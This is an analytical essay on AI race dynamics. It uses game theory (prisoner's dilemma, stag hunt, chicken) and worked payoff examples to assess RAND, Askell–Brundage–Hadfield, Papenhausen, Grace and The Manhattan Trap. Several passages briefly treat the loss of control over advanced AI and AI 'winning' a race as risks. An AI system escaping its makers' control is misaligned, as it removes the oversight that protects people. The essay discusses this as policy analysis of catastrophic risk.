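# AI safety cooperation as a stag hunt rather than a prisoner's dilemma

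## How the prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt differ

Many writers describe competition to build advanced AI as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side gains by racing no matter what the other does, although both would do better if both held back. Others think it is a stag hunt, in which each side would rather hold back if the other does too. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) takes the stag hunt view of a contest between the United States and China over superintelligence (AI that greatly exceeds human performance in nearly all domains), and *Against racing to AGI* (2025) takes the same view of the race to artificial general intelligence (AI with roughly the full range of human abilities).

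The prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt are both from game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. A game consists of players, the choices open to each, and a payoff for each player in every combination of choices. The payoff is a number representing how much the player values the outcome, all things considered.

### The two games

Take two players, A and B, who each either cooperate or defect. In the case of AI, to cooperate is to show restraint, for instance by pausing, slowing down or keeping up safety work, and to defect is to race. Four letters stand for A's payoffs:

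| | B cooperates | B defects |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A cooperates | R | S |
| A defects | T | P |

The letters stand for reward, sucker's payoff, temptation and punishment. B's payoffs are the same with the roles reversed. A Nash equilibrium is a combination of choices in which no player can gain by changing only its own choice. It need not be a good outcome for any player.

*Explaining Cooperation Under Anarchy* (Oye 1985), a study of how states cooperate with no government above them, uses the usual story to illustrate the prisoner's dilemma. The authorities hold two suspects but can prove only a minor charge. If both keep quiet, both get a light sentence (R). If only one talks, that suspect goes free (T) and the other gets a very heavy sentence (S). If both talk, both get a moderate sentence (P). A game is a prisoner's dilemma when its payoffs rank T > R > P > S. Each suspect does better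 by talking, whether the other keeps quiet (T > R) or talks (P > S). Both therefore talk, which makes mutual defection the only Nash equilibrium, and both serve longer than if both had kept quiet (R > P).

A stag hunt is a game in which R > T, P > S, and R > P. A does best to cooperate if B cooperates and to defect if B defects. Mutual cooperation and mutual defection are both equilibria, and both players prefer mutual cooperation. The game is also called a trust dilemma, the term used in *The Manhattan Trap*, and an assurance game, a name that the philosopher Brian Skyrms traces to the economist Amartya Sen in *The Stag Hunt* (2001).

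In *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence*, Clifton (2020) calls T − R "greed" and P − S "fear". Greed is the gain from defecting against someone who cooperates, and fear is the loss A avoids by defecting against someone who defects. Both are positive in a prisoner's dilemma, but only fear is positive in a stag hunt.

### Rousseau's hunters

The stag hunt comes from Jean-Jacques Rousseau's *Discourse on Inequality* (1755), which imagines how early humans got their first crude idea of mutual commitment. Men hunting a deer together each understood that they had to stay at their posts. But if a hare came within reach of one of them, he went after it "without scruple" and worried very little about what his companions lost.

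Rousseau's story differs slightly from the modern stag hunt. He gives no payoffs, and his hunters leave their posts because they cannot look ahead (they "did not even dream about tomorrow"), not because they doubt one another. One could even read them as preferring a hare now to a share of the stag later. In that case the payoff for defecting alone (T) would be greater than the payoff for mutual cooperation (R), and the game would not be a stag hunt.

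Later readers introduced the doubt. *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) ranks the hunters' outcomes from best to worst and matches each to one in arms policy: (1) all trap the stag together (everyone disarms), (2) one chases a rabbit while the others stay at their posts (he is armed while others are not), (3) all chase rabbits (an arms race, with a high risk of war), and (4) one stays at his post while another runs off (he is disarmed while others are armed). In the letters above, that is R > T > P > S. The hunt can fail even though every hunter has the same first choice, because a hunter may suspect that another does not understand the situation, cannot control himself when he sees a rabbit, or distrusts some third member of the party. If he voices this suspicion, he makes things worse, because the others then have more reason to expect him to leave.

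Jervis thought that states differ from the hunters in more than scale. A government satisfied with the status quo cannot bind its successors to stay satisfied. States also try to control land and resources beyond their borders to protect what they have. Many of the steps a state takes to make itself safer make other states less safe, which is the "security dilemma" of the title.

Skyrms (2004), in *The Stag Hunt and the Evolution of Social Structure*, used the game more generally, as a model of the social contract. Living without the contract is an equilibrium, because anyone who works for it alone wastes the effort. Living under it is also an equilibrium, and the hard part is getting from the first to the second. Skyrms found the same structure in David Hume's example of two men in a rowing boat, who make progress only if both row, and each of whom does worst if he rows alone.

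### Changing one payoff at a time

If R = 3, T = 5, P = 1 and S = 0, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. When B holds back, A gets 5 by racing and 3 by holding back. When B races, A gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back.

Lowering T from 5 to 2, with the other payoffs unchanged, turns the prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt. Racing against a restrained rival then yields 2, less than the 3 from joint restraint, but racing against a rival who also races still yields 1, more than the 0 from holding back.

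If we instead lower P in the prisoner's dilemma from 1 to −1, racing together becomes the worst outcome for either side. But T is still 5 and R is still 3, so A would still race if it expected B to hold back. The result is chicken, a game in which each side wants to do the opposite of the other. It is usually described as two drivers heading straight at each other, each hoping the other will swerve. In the equilibria where neither side chooses at random, one side races and the other holds back.

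In the argument about AI, "a race would be terrible for everyone" is a statement about P. Lowering P can turn a prisoner's dilemma into chicken, but never into a stag hunt. For a stag hunt, racing *alone* has to be worse than mutual restraint. *The Manhattan Trap* argues that it is, because a state building superintelligence would risk war, loss of control and upheaval at home. But the paper requires only that the chance of such disasters be "non-negligible", which is too weak a condition as it stands. In the example, the risks would have to reduce the value of racing alone by more than 2.

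A British army memorandum of 1903, which Jervis quotes in a footnote, shows how easily planners can overlook the comparison between R and T. It recommended that Britain build a railway to Seistan, near the border of Persia and Afghanistan, after considering what would follow if Britain built alone, if Russia built alone and if both built. It never mentioned the possibility that neither would build, so it had no R to compare with T, Britain's payoff from building alone.

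The other two games in the set are harmony, in which each side cooperates whatever the other does, and deadlock, in which each side defects whatever the other does and prefers mutual defection to mutual cooperation.

| Game | R | T | P | S | Equilibria |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 3 | 5 | 1 | 0 | Both defect |
| Stag hunt | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 | Both cooperate, or both defect |
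| Chicken | 3 | 5 | −1 | 0 | One defects, the other cooperates |
| Harmony | 3 | 2 | −1 | 0 | Both cooperate |
| Deadlock | 3 | 5 | 4 | 0 | Both defect |

Bruns (2018) describes the same path, in which switching the ranking of outcomes turns the prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt and then into a game without conflict. With the payoffs used here, lowering T to 2 produces the stag hunt, and then lowering P to −1 produces the game without conflict.

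Deadlock is easy to overlook because from outside it looks just like a failed stag hunt. In *The Theory of Games and the Problem of International Cooperation* (1983), Wagner argued that the prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt are usually inadequate models of the international conflicts that scholars had explained with them. Oye passes on the practical advice to consider first that two states in conflict may have no common interest, and only then to ask why they failed to realize it.

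A short description of an AI risk usually doesn't settle which game it is. In *GT-HARMBENCH*, Cobben, Huang and colleagues (2026) had a language model match the entries in a large catalogue of AI risks to six standard games. The 604 entries that involved real strategic interaction fitted about three games each on average. The matching was deliberately generous, so this figure probably overstates the ambiguity. Still, the paper's example of a prisoner's dilemma is a capability race and its example of a stag hunt is the adoption of safe practices, and the same two companies could easily face both.

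### How much trust is enough

In a stag hunt A should cooperate if it is confident enough that B will. How confident follows from the payoffs. Let p be the probability, in A's judgment, that B cooperates. Then A can expect:

- from cooperating: pR + (1 − p)S
- from defecting: pT + (1 − p)P

Cooperating is at least as good when

p(R − T) ≥ (1 − p)(P − S).

On the left is what A would give up by racing against a restrained rival, weighted by the chance that the rival is restrained. On the right is what A would lose by holding back against a racer, weighted by the chance of that. Solving for p gives the trust threshold:

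p ≥ (P − S) / [(R − T) + (P − S)].

For the stag hunt with R = 3, T = 2, P = 1 and S = 0, the threshold is 1 / (1 + 1), or 1/2. If A thinks there is a 60 percent chance that B will hold back, A's expected payoff is 1.8 from cooperating and 1.6 from racing. At 40 percent, it is 1.2 from cooperating and 1.4 from racing.

In the prisoner's dilemma R − T is negative, so no value of p satisfies the condition, and A should race even if it is certain that B will not. In chicken both differences are negative, which reverses the direction of the condition. With the numbers above, A should hold back only if it thinks the chance of B holding back is 1/3 or less.

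In a stag hunt between players who are unsure of each other, the threshold depends on the size of the gaps between outcomes, not only on their ranking. Oye wrote that in games played only once, only the ranking matters in theory, which is right for the prisoner's dilemma but not for this kind of stag hunt. Suppose being the only one to hold back becomes much worse, so that S falls from 0 to −3. The ranking stays the same, but the threshold rises to 4 / (1 + 4), or 4/5. In Jervis's example, a hunter who will starve unless he eats today is likely to take the rabbit, even if he likes venison better and trusts the others highly.

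*The Manhattan Trap* states that the required confidence falls as the gap between the two equilibria, R − P, widens. This holds if T and S stay fixed, but a wider gap alone does not lower the threshold. In the example, raising R from 3 to 4 lowers the threshold from 1/2 to 1/3. If R instead rises to 13 and T to 12, the gap grows from 2 to 12 but the threshold remains 1/2. The threshold also stays the same if P and S fall by the same amount, as they would if a disaster hit the country that held back as hard as the one that raced.

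Game theorists rank the equilibria in two ways. The payoff-dominant equilibrium is the one both players prefer, which in a stag hunt is always mutual cooperation. The risk-dominant equilibrium is the safer one under uncertainty. In a symmetric stag hunt, it is the one a player would aim for if it thought the other equally likely to cooperate or defect. Cooperation is therefore the safer choice when the threshold is below 1/2, and defection is safer when it is above 1/2. In the example with T = 2, the threshold is exactly 1/2, so neither choice is safer.

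In Skyrms's version, a hare is worth 3 whatever the other hunter does, a shared stag is worth 4, and hunting stag alone is worth 0. Hunting stag has the higher expected payoff only if the other hunter is more than 3/4 likely to do the same, so hunting hare is risk-dominant. The same threshold applies in a large population where the more successful strategy spreads. If more than 75 percent hunt stag, stag hunting takes over, and if fewer do, everyone ends up hunting hare. People in a series of experiments that Skyrms reports were somewhat bolder than this might suggest, as stag was the most common choice in the first round, even where it was a risk. Partners were drawn at random, and the outcome over later rounds depended on how many in the group had started out hunting stag.

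### What each game calls for

Trust doesn't help in a prisoner's dilemma played once. Even if A is certain that B will hold back, A still gets 5 from racing and only 3 from holding back, so the payoffs have to change for A to cooperate. An enforceable penalty of 3 on whoever races alone would lower T to 2, making the game a stag hunt. If the penalty also applied when both raced, P would fall to −2 and the game would become harmony. Oye gives examples of states changing their own payoffs, such as stationing troops on an ally's troubled frontier to make deserting the ally more damaging to themselves.

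Repeated play can also turn a prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt. Skyrms supposes that after each round there is a 60 percent chance of another, and that each player either always defects or cooperates until the other defects and then always defects. With the prisoner's dilemma numbers used here, two conditional cooperators can expect 7.5 each over the whole series (R), and two constant defectors 2.5 each (P). A constant defector who meets a conditional cooperator gets 5 in the first round and can expect 6.5 in total (T), while the other can expect 1.5 (S). These payoffs form a stag hunt, again with a threshold of 1/2. As Skyrms puts it, repetition has turned the problem of cooperation into the stag hunt's problem without solving it, and a player who expects the other to defect will still defect.

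A stag hunt requires assurance, meaning that each side has grounds to put the chance of the other's cooperation above the threshold. This is easier to supply than what a prisoner's dilemma requires. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, point out that any adjustment that solves a prisoner's dilemma would also solve a stag hunt. *The Manhattan Trap* relies on verification, ways for one party to check that another is keeping to an agreement. Verification can change beliefs without changing the payoffs, and it does not have to be perfect, since the threshold is always below certainty. A threshold of 4/5 requires much more reliable verification than one of 1/2. Jervis adds that a state that could survive being cheated needs less assurance in advance, because it can wait to see what the other does and respond.

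Assurance can backfire if the game is really chicken, because an inspection that convinces A that B is holding back gives A a reason to race.

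## What Askell, Brundage and Hadfield argued about AI companies

In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, who all worked at OpenAI at the time, examined why AI companies might invest too little in safety and what would make them willing to invest more. The paper doesn't claim that AI development is a stag hunt, although people often cite it for that claim.

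### Weak incentives and the race to be first

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield define responsible development as making AI systems safe, secure and socially beneficial. It includes testing systems before release and dropping projects that can't meet a high standard. In most industries, customers pay less for products they know to be unsafe, courts hold companies liable for harm, and regulators set minimum standards. The authors argue that all three pressures are weaker for AI.

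Customers can't easily judge how safe a complex AI system is, and even its developers may not know. The people a system harms are often not its customers. For example, a biased tool for assessing defendants before trial hurts the defendants, not the court that bought it. Liability is a weaker deterrent when a disaster would cause more damage than the company could ever pay for. In 2019 few regulations dealt with AI specifically, and a company that disliked one country's rules could generally move to another.

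Competition can weaken the incentives further. Safety work takes time, and a slower company may lose any first-mover advantage (the extra benefit of developing a technology before a rival), such as locking in customers or hiring scarce researchers. If one company cuts safety work to go faster, its rivals can expect to fall behind, so they have a reason to cut theirs too. In the worst case, this continues until even winning is barely worthwhile. Drug companies also gain from reaching the market early, but Askell, Brundage and Hadfield think regulation, liability and market pressure stop them from racing to the bottom in the same way.

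All this depends on companies gaining an advantage from being first. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield cite research that companies entering a market late often do better, partly because they can build on the leader's work. They say they are analyzing "more pessimistic scenarios", in which there is at least a moderate first-mover advantage. To examine a bad case, they also assume that companies care only about profit, though they don't believe this.

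The idea of an AI race to the bottom has an earlier source in Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, which a journal published in 2016. In their model n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability drawn at random between 0 and μ, and picks a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins, and its AI works with probability s and causes a disaster otherwise. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e measures enmity. If no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, each chooses

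s = μ / (en),

or full safety if μ is at least en. With two teams, e = 1 and μ = 1, each chooses s = 1/2, and the chance of disaster is 1/2. With five teams it is 4/5. The two teams would both do better at full safety (an expected payoff of 1/2 each instead of 1/4), but from there either would gain by cutting safety a little. In this respect the model resembles a prisoner's dilemma, since mutual restraint is not an equilibrium.

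In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) class this model as a static game, in which developers decide only once. They list the 2019 paper among works that analyze AI competition without a formal model, though the paper does contain a payoff table that uses letters instead of numbers.

### Five factors that favor cooperation

In that table, a company cooperates if it keeps up an acceptable level of investment in responsible development, and defects if it doesn't. Cooperating companies can still compete hard on research and products. The table's a, b, c and d are the R, S, T and P used here, and p is again the probability a company gives to its rival's cooperation. In the paper, cooperation is rational when it has the higher expected payoff, which is the same condition used to find the trust threshold. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield derive five factors from this condition,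 and OpenAI's accompanying blog post, *Why responsible AI development needs cooperation on safety* (2019), illustrates each one.

| Factor | Change | Example from OpenAI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| High trust | p rises | Companies disclose what they invest in safety |
| Shared upside | R rises | Fraud and risk specialists from different companies meet to discuss their work |
| Low exposure | S rises | Electronics makers had to give up lead solder to sell in the EU, so a maker that kept using it did the others little harm |
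| Low advantage | T falls | A company that departs from the USB standard makes connectors that don't fit most devices |
| Shared downside | P falls | After the Three Mile Island accident, the nuclear power industry set up its own body to evaluate plants |

(One of the paper's footnotes appears to swap S and T by mistake. The table follows the main text.)

How much each payoff matters depends on p, the probability a company assigns to its rival cooperating. The advantage of cooperating over defecting is p(R − T) − (1 − p)(P − S). If a company is 90 percent sure its rival will cooperate, a change in R or T affects this advantage nine times as much as an equal change in P or S. If it is only 10 percent sure, a change in P or S has nine times the effect. Among companies that distrust one another, then, reducing the loss to a company that is careful alone would encourage cooperation more than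 increasing the reward for joint care by the same amount.

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield's claim about trust is too general. In the prisoner's dilemma with T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0, a company gives up 1 by cooperating if its rival defects, but 2 if its rival cooperates, so more trust makes defecting more attractive. They exclude anti-coordination games, such as chicken, from their claim, but they should also have excluded prisoner's dilemmas like this one. If both companies prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection, a stag hunt is the only game in which rising trust can lead a company to switch from defecting to cooperating.

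### Four strategies

The authors propose four strategies that they expect to help with at least one factor without doing much harm to the others.

- **Promote accurate beliefs about the opportunities for cooperation.** For example, the signatories of the Asilomar AI Principles, a 2017 statement, committed themselves to avoiding an arms race. Public commitments like this let each party know that others share its concern.
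- **Collaborate on research and engineering.** Companies could jointly create datasets for safety research. The authors add that such work has to comply with antitrust law, which is a real obstacle. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, argues that the risk of antitrust scrutiny may deter American AI companies even from collaboration that is clearly beneficial.
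- **Open more of AI development to oversight.** A company could offer bug bounties, which reward outsiders for finding faults in its systems. The authors favor increasing openness step by step, so that neither side has much to gain from defecting at any one stage.
- **Reward high safety standards.** Companies that meet them might get early access to the newest computing hardware. Well-designed incentives could improve all five factors at once.

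In the older race model, with two teams, e = 1 and μ = 1, the chance of disaster rises from 1/2 to 2/3 if each team learns its own capability. Armstrong and colleagues concluded that information about capabilities tends to increase the danger, though they also noted that secrecy can make it harder to build trust. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield mainly want companies to show how careful they are, not how close they are to winning, but an inspection could easily reveal both.

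### Where the stag hunt appears

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield mention the stag hunt only in two of the paper's footnotes. In note 49, citing the economist Paul Seabright, they observe that a repeated prisoner's dilemma may have payoffs more like those of a stag hunt. In note 52, they give the stag hunt as an example of a problem easier to solve than a prisoner's dilemma. They do not state in either note that AI companies are in a stag hunt, and OpenAI's blog post mentions neither game.

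The main text uses a broader term, "collective action problem." Askell, Brundage and Hadfield adapt a definition from the social theorist Jon Elster, in which everyone would be better off if all cooperated but each person does better by defecting "regardless of what others do." They change the last part to "given what we expect others will do," so the definition also covers stag hunts where trust is low. In a stag hunt with a trust threshold of 1/2, two companies have a collective action problem if each puts the other's chance of cooperating at 40 percent, but not if each puts it at 60 percent.

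This definition and the paper's references to trust thresholds probably explain why readers associate the paper with the stag hunt. But its description of the race to the bottom fits the prisoner's dilemma better. There the authors write that cutting safety is in each company's interest and that if all companies do so there is "a single equilibrium." A stag hunt, by contrast, has an equilibrium in which everyone cooperates.

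*Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (2023) attributes the opposite view to the paper, that well-meaning developers face a prisoner's dilemma if responsible development costs anything extra. This is also too strong, because Askell, Brundage and Hadfield call it an open question whether an AI race would produce a collective action problem and accept that companies have less reason to race if being first brings little advantage.

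### How repetition produces a stag hunt

The paper leaves note 49's point without a derivation. Skyrms's example, with its 60 percent chance of another round, is one case of it, and the general derivation is short. Keep the same payoffs (5, 3, 1 and 0) and the same two strategies, constant defection and conditional cooperation, and let δ be the discount factor, the value of a payoff in the next round relative to the same payoff now. (It can also stand for the chance that there will be a next round.) Over the whole series:

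- two conditional cooperators get 3 / (1 − δ) each
- two constant defectors get 1 / (1 − δ) each
- a constant defector who meets a conditional cooperator gets 5 + δ / (1 − δ)
- that conditional cooperator gets δ / (1 − δ).

Mutual cooperation is an equilibrium if its total payoff to each player is at least as large as the total from defecting against a cooperator. Multiplying both totals by 1 − δ gives 3 ≥ 5 − 4δ, or δ ≥ 0.5. Mutual defection is an equilibrium for any δ. When δ is at least 0.5, putting the four totals into the formula for the trust threshold gives (1 − δ) / (3δ − 1).

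| δ | R | T | P | S | Trust threshold |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.4 | 5 | 5.67 | 1.67 | 0.67 | None (prisoner's dilemma) |
| 0.5 | 6 | 6 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.6 | 7.5 | 6.5 | 2.5 | 1.5 | 1/2 |
| 0.8 | 15 | 9 | 5 | 4 | 1/7 |

The threshold falls quickly because a company that trusts a defector loses only 1, in the first round, however long the series lasts. The gain from cooperating with a cooperator (R − T) grows from 0 at δ = 0.5 to 6 at δ = 0.8. Skyrms notes that cooperation also becomes risk-dominant if repetition is likely enough. With these payoffs, that happens when δ is above 0.6.

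Real companies have more than two strategies, so the repeated game is harder than the table suggests. The forum post *Most Prisoner's Dilemmas are Stag Hunts; Most Stag Hunts are Schelling Problems* points out that a repeated prisoner's dilemma has many cooperative equilibria, some better for one player and some for the other. Suppose A defects in every third round and threatens to defect forever if B ever defects. B then averages 2 per round and A about 3.67. If B is patient enough, it will accept, because permanent mutual defection would give it only 1 per round. But B could make the same demand of A, and if neither gives way, they may both end up defecting. Companies that all want a safety agreement could still fail to reach one because they disagree about who should give up more.

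Askell, Brundage and Hadfield thought that using one-shot games was more likely to make them too pessimistic than too optimistic. They also pointed out that AI development might be a continuing effort to stay ahead, with no finish line, which would mean many rounds. But in note 26 they conceded that if progress is very rapid, responsible development might be closer to a one-shot game. In the table, that would mean moving up from the row for 0.8 toward the row for 0.4, where the prisoner's dilemma returns.

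Repetition also helps only if companies can tell what their rivals did in earlier rounds. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield acknowledge that they simplify by assuming each company perfectly understands the other's actions, when in practice it may be unclear whether a company is keeping an agreement. They also treat cooperation as all or nothing, although companies can invest more or less in safety. Finally, they assume that defection is deliberate, but a company could defect by accident if it didn't foresee the consequences of investing very little.

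### An earlier use of the stag hunt

At least one writer had applied the stag hunt to AI before 2019. In *A Theory of International AI Coordination*, published in the Yale Review of International Studies in June 2018, Ehrik Aldana considered whether the United States and China would keep to an agreement on AI safety. Aldana treated the stag hunt as one of four possible games, along with the prisoner's dilemma, chicken and deadlock. Which one applies depends on how likely each country thinks beneficial and harmful AI are, how large it thinks the benefits and harms would be, and how the agreement divides the benefits. Aldana expected a stag hunt when the perceived harm of AI was much greater than the perceived benefit.

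The essay's numerical example of a stag hunt is actually a harmony game. For country A the payoffs are R = 0.19, T = −4.81, S = −4.91 and P = −10.1, so A does better to cooperate even if B defects, and the same is true of B. The reason is the formulas' assumption that an agreement keeps its full value for both countries after one defects. Under this assumption, no stag hunt can arise as long as each country expects the agreement to do more good than harm. If one country's defection instead ended the agreement for both, the game would be a stag hunt whenever developing AI alone was worth something to each country, but less than the agreement.

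## When racing to build advanced AI has stag hunt payoffs

In Aldana's essay, the type of game depends on how much harm each country expects from AI. The same is true in several later models with simpler payoffs, which readers can use to calculate how large the risk must be to turn a prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt.

### RAND's model of two countries

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a report from the research organization RAND, model two countries that each choose between a baseline pace of development and an accelerated pace that gives less priority to reducing risk. Cooperating means keeping to the baseline pace. Even two cooperating countries are therefore still developing artificial general intelligence (AGI), and exactly one of them will get there first. Four quantities determine the payoffs (in this model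 A and B are payoffs, not players):

- A is the payoff to the country that develops AGI first.
- B is the payoff to the other country.
- x is the chance that a country at the baseline pace comes first against one that accelerates. It is less than 1/2.
- c is the cost that both countries bear if either accelerates. It stands for dangers such as misuse, loss of control and war.

If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of coming first. The expected payoffs are then:

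- R = 0.5A + 0.5B
- T = (1 − x)A + xB − c
- P = 0.5A + 0.5B − c
- S = xA + (1 − x)B − c

Accelerating against a restrained rival adds (0.5 − x)(A − B) to a country's expected payoff and subtracts c. If this gain exceeds c, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. If c is larger, mutual restraint and mutual acceleration are both equilibria, and Abraham and colleagues call this a coordination game. It is also a stag hunt, because both countries prefer mutual restraint to mutual acceleration. The title of their report therefore describes only half of its result.

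A country that holds back while its rival accelerates bears c anyway, so holding back alone always costs it (0.5 − x)(A − B) compared with accelerating too. The general formula then gives a trust threshold of (0.5 − x)(A − B) / c. If A = 10, B = 2 and x = 0.25, the top of that fraction is 2, and the results are:

| c | R | T | P | S | Game | Trust threshold |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
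| 1 | 6 | 7 | 5 | 3 | Prisoner's dilemma | None |
| 3 | 6 | 5 | 3 | 1 | Stag hunt | 2/3 |
| 8 | 6 | 0 | −2 | −4 | Stag hunt | 1/4 |

Abraham and colleagues summarize the condition by comparing the risks of acceleration with the first-mover advantage. This makes the condition sound stricter than it is. In the example, the first-mover advantage, A − B, is 8, but c only has to exceed 2. Accelerating against a restrained rival raises a country's chance of coming first from 50 to 75 percent, so its expected gain is only a quarter of the advantage. Even if accelerating guaranteed coming first, c would only have to exceed half the advantage.

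In a repeated version, AGI arrives in each round with a fixed probability, and until it does, the countries collect returns from ordinary progress in AI. Mutual restraint can last even when (0.5 − x)(A − B) exceeds c if AGI is probably many rounds away, joint restraint yields higher returns in the meantime than joint acceleration, and each country responds to any acceleration by accelerating permanently.

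The results in the table depend on the assumption that c is the same whether one country accelerates or both do. Abraham and colleagues suggest relaxing it in future work. Suppose c is 1 if one country accelerates but 4 if both do. P falls to 2, below S at 3, and the first row of the table becomes chicken. If c is 3 for one and 6 for both, P is 0 and S is 1, and the second row becomes harmony. So a danger that grows with the number of racers can remove the stag hunt as well as the prisoner's dilemma.

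### How likely catastrophe has to be

RAND's c combines the probability of a disaster with its severity. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* (Papenhausen, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, separates them. It responds to people who think no agreement to stop could last, such as Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. He wrote in 2024 that any arms control arrangement for superintelligence looked extremely unstable because breaking out would be too easy and the prize too great.

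Hunter Ash objects to the comparison with nuclear weapons. A country can build nuclear weapons without using them, and it doesn't use them because its enemy would fire back. But if superintelligence is as dangerous as its critics think, building it is the same as using it. A country that has held back cannot retaliate, so it loses if its rival secretly builds a superintelligence that stays under control. Ash concludes that deterrence fails unless the probability of catastrophe is "well north of 50%".

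In Papenhausen's model, cooperating means not building superintelligence at all. If neither side builds, each gets 0. A side that wins the race and keeps control of its AI gets W, and the loser gets −W. If the winner loses control, which happens with probability q, both sides get −D. When both build, each is equally likely to win. That gives:

- R = 0
- T = (1 − q)W − qD
- P = −qD
- S = −(1 − q)W − qD

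The game is a stag hunt (R > T) when q > W / (W + D). If catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good (D = 9W), q has to exceed 10 percent. Ash's threshold of 50 percent is right only for someone who thinks catastrophe is exactly as bad as winning is good (D = W). Papenhausen finds it plausible that D is at least 99W, which would lower the threshold to 1 percent or less.

Crossing that line doesn't mean that the two sides will cooperate. Putting the same payoffs into the general formula gives a trust threshold of (1 − q)W / (qD), which is still 100 percent at the crossover:

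| q | Threshold if D = W | Threshold if D = 9W | Threshold if D = 99W |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | None | None | 19% |
| 10% | None | 100% | 9% |
| 20% | None | 44% | 4% |
| 50% | 100% | 11% | 1% |

Papenhausen notes that Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Elon Musk have both put the danger at 10 percent or more, and infers that by the AI companies' own estimates an agreement with China is possible, at least as far as game theory goes. If q is exactly 10 percent, this inference depends almost entirely on D. If D = 99W, even a small chance that China will hold back is enough to justify doing the same, but if D = 9W, holding back is justified only if China is certain to do so.

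Papenhausen also shows that the crossover doesn't depend on how bad it is to lose, so Ash's fear of losing can't turn a stag hunt into a prisoner's dilemma. But the same fear raises the trust threshold. If D = 9W and q is 20 percent, making losing as bad as catastrophe (−9W instead of −W) lowers P from −1.8W to −5W and S from −2.6W to −9W, while T stays at −W. The threshold rises from 44 to 80 percent, so Ash could accept that the game is a stag hunt and still have a good reason to race.

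### Grace's earlier games

Papenhausen credits Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts with making the point first. In *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022), Grace started from two extreme games. An ordinary arms race is a prisoner's dilemma in which weapons cost 1 and a country that arms alone takes 10 from the other. In a "suicide race", any building destroys everything, so nobody gains by building, even if others build.

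Grace then supposed that building leads to disaster half the time and to the ordinary arms race otherwise. Averaging the two games gives R = 0, T = −1, P = −6 and S = −10, so each player now wants to do what the other does. The trust threshold is 80 percent, which is high given the even odds of extinction, because losing to a rival is again as bad as extinction. With the other numbers unchanged, the game is a prisoner's dilemma if the chance of disaster is below 45 percent and harmony if it is above 90 percent. Grace stressed that the numbers were made up, and used them to show that one can't simply assume an arms race.

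Racing looks even worse in a more detailed model from the same post. Each player divides its effort between safety and speed, and half of one player's safety work also benefits the other. In one example, unaligned AGI (AGI that doesn't do what its makers intend) has only a 7 percent chance of causing doom, and the opponent puts everything into speed. The player's best response is still to put everything into safety. The player gives up any chance of coming first but brings the likely winner halfway to full safety, which is worth more. In this case S is greater than P, so the player has no reason to race even if its rival certainly will.

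In *AI Is Not an Arms Race* (2023), an essay for Time, Grace added that the winner of an AI race may be advanced AI itself, so rushing could be the losing move. *AI as a Trojan horse race* (Grace, 2026) responds to the common objection that AI companies are plainly racing. Cities might compete to drag the biggest wooden horse through their gates without knowing whether it held treasure or enemy soldiers, and their haste would not show whether racing was in their interest. The speed of AI development is therefore weak evidence for a prisoner's dilemma, since players in a stag hunt also race when they distrust one another, and players who misjudge the danger may race in any game.

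### The premises of *The Manhattan Trap*

The models so far take the level of danger as an input. *The Manhattan Trap*, by Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman, instead tries to derive it from the premises of those who want to race. These premises are that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, and that states understand this and care above all about their own survival. The advantage would be decisive only if progress were too rapid for rivals to keep up and the new system undermined nuclear deterrence. Katzke and Futerman argue that these same conditions increase the risks of war, loss of control and concentrated power. To produce a stag hunt, the risks have to make racing while the other side holds back (T) worse than mutual restraint (R).

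The risk of war is the clearest reason that racing can have stag hunt payoffs. A nuclear-armed rival that expects to lose its deterrent has a reason to attack the racing state's data centers and chip factories before that state finishes its project. Katzke and Futerman see only three ways for the racing state to avoid this danger. Its rivals might not understand what superintelligence means, but then there would be no race to win. The state might keep its project secret, which they think is unlikely at the necessary scale. Or its rivals might believe they could win, which requires a race so close that it leaves no time for safety. This implies that a state may be in more danger of attack when it races alone than when its rival is racing too. The threat of attack also makes holding back less risky for the rival, which would no longer have to choose between racing and submitting.

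It is less clear that the risk of losing control makes the race a stag hunt. A system able to defeat the world's armies would threaten its own makers if they lost control of it, and very rapid progress would leave them little time to develop safeguards. Both lower T. But Katzke and Futerman also argue that competition draws resources away from research on control, and a state with a restrained rival is under much less of this pressure and could use its lead to be careful. In Papenhausen's model with D = 9W, suppose the chance of catastrophe is 5 percent when one side builds alone and 30 percent when both do. T is then 0.5W, R is 0, S is −1.4W and P is −2.7W, so the game is chicken. It can be a stag hunt only if building alone is dangerous enough, even without the pressure of a race, to bring T below R.

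How much the risk of concentrated power deters racing depends on who is deciding. Katzke and Futerman expect that whoever controlled a superintelligence would gain decisive power at home as well as abroad, perhaps enough for a coup, and that liberal democracy in the United States might not survive. Citizens would see this as a reason not to race alone, but the officials or executives who expected to control the system might see it as a reason to do so. The risk is also a weaker deterrent for a government that already concentrates power, unless its leaders fear that the project's managers would replace them.

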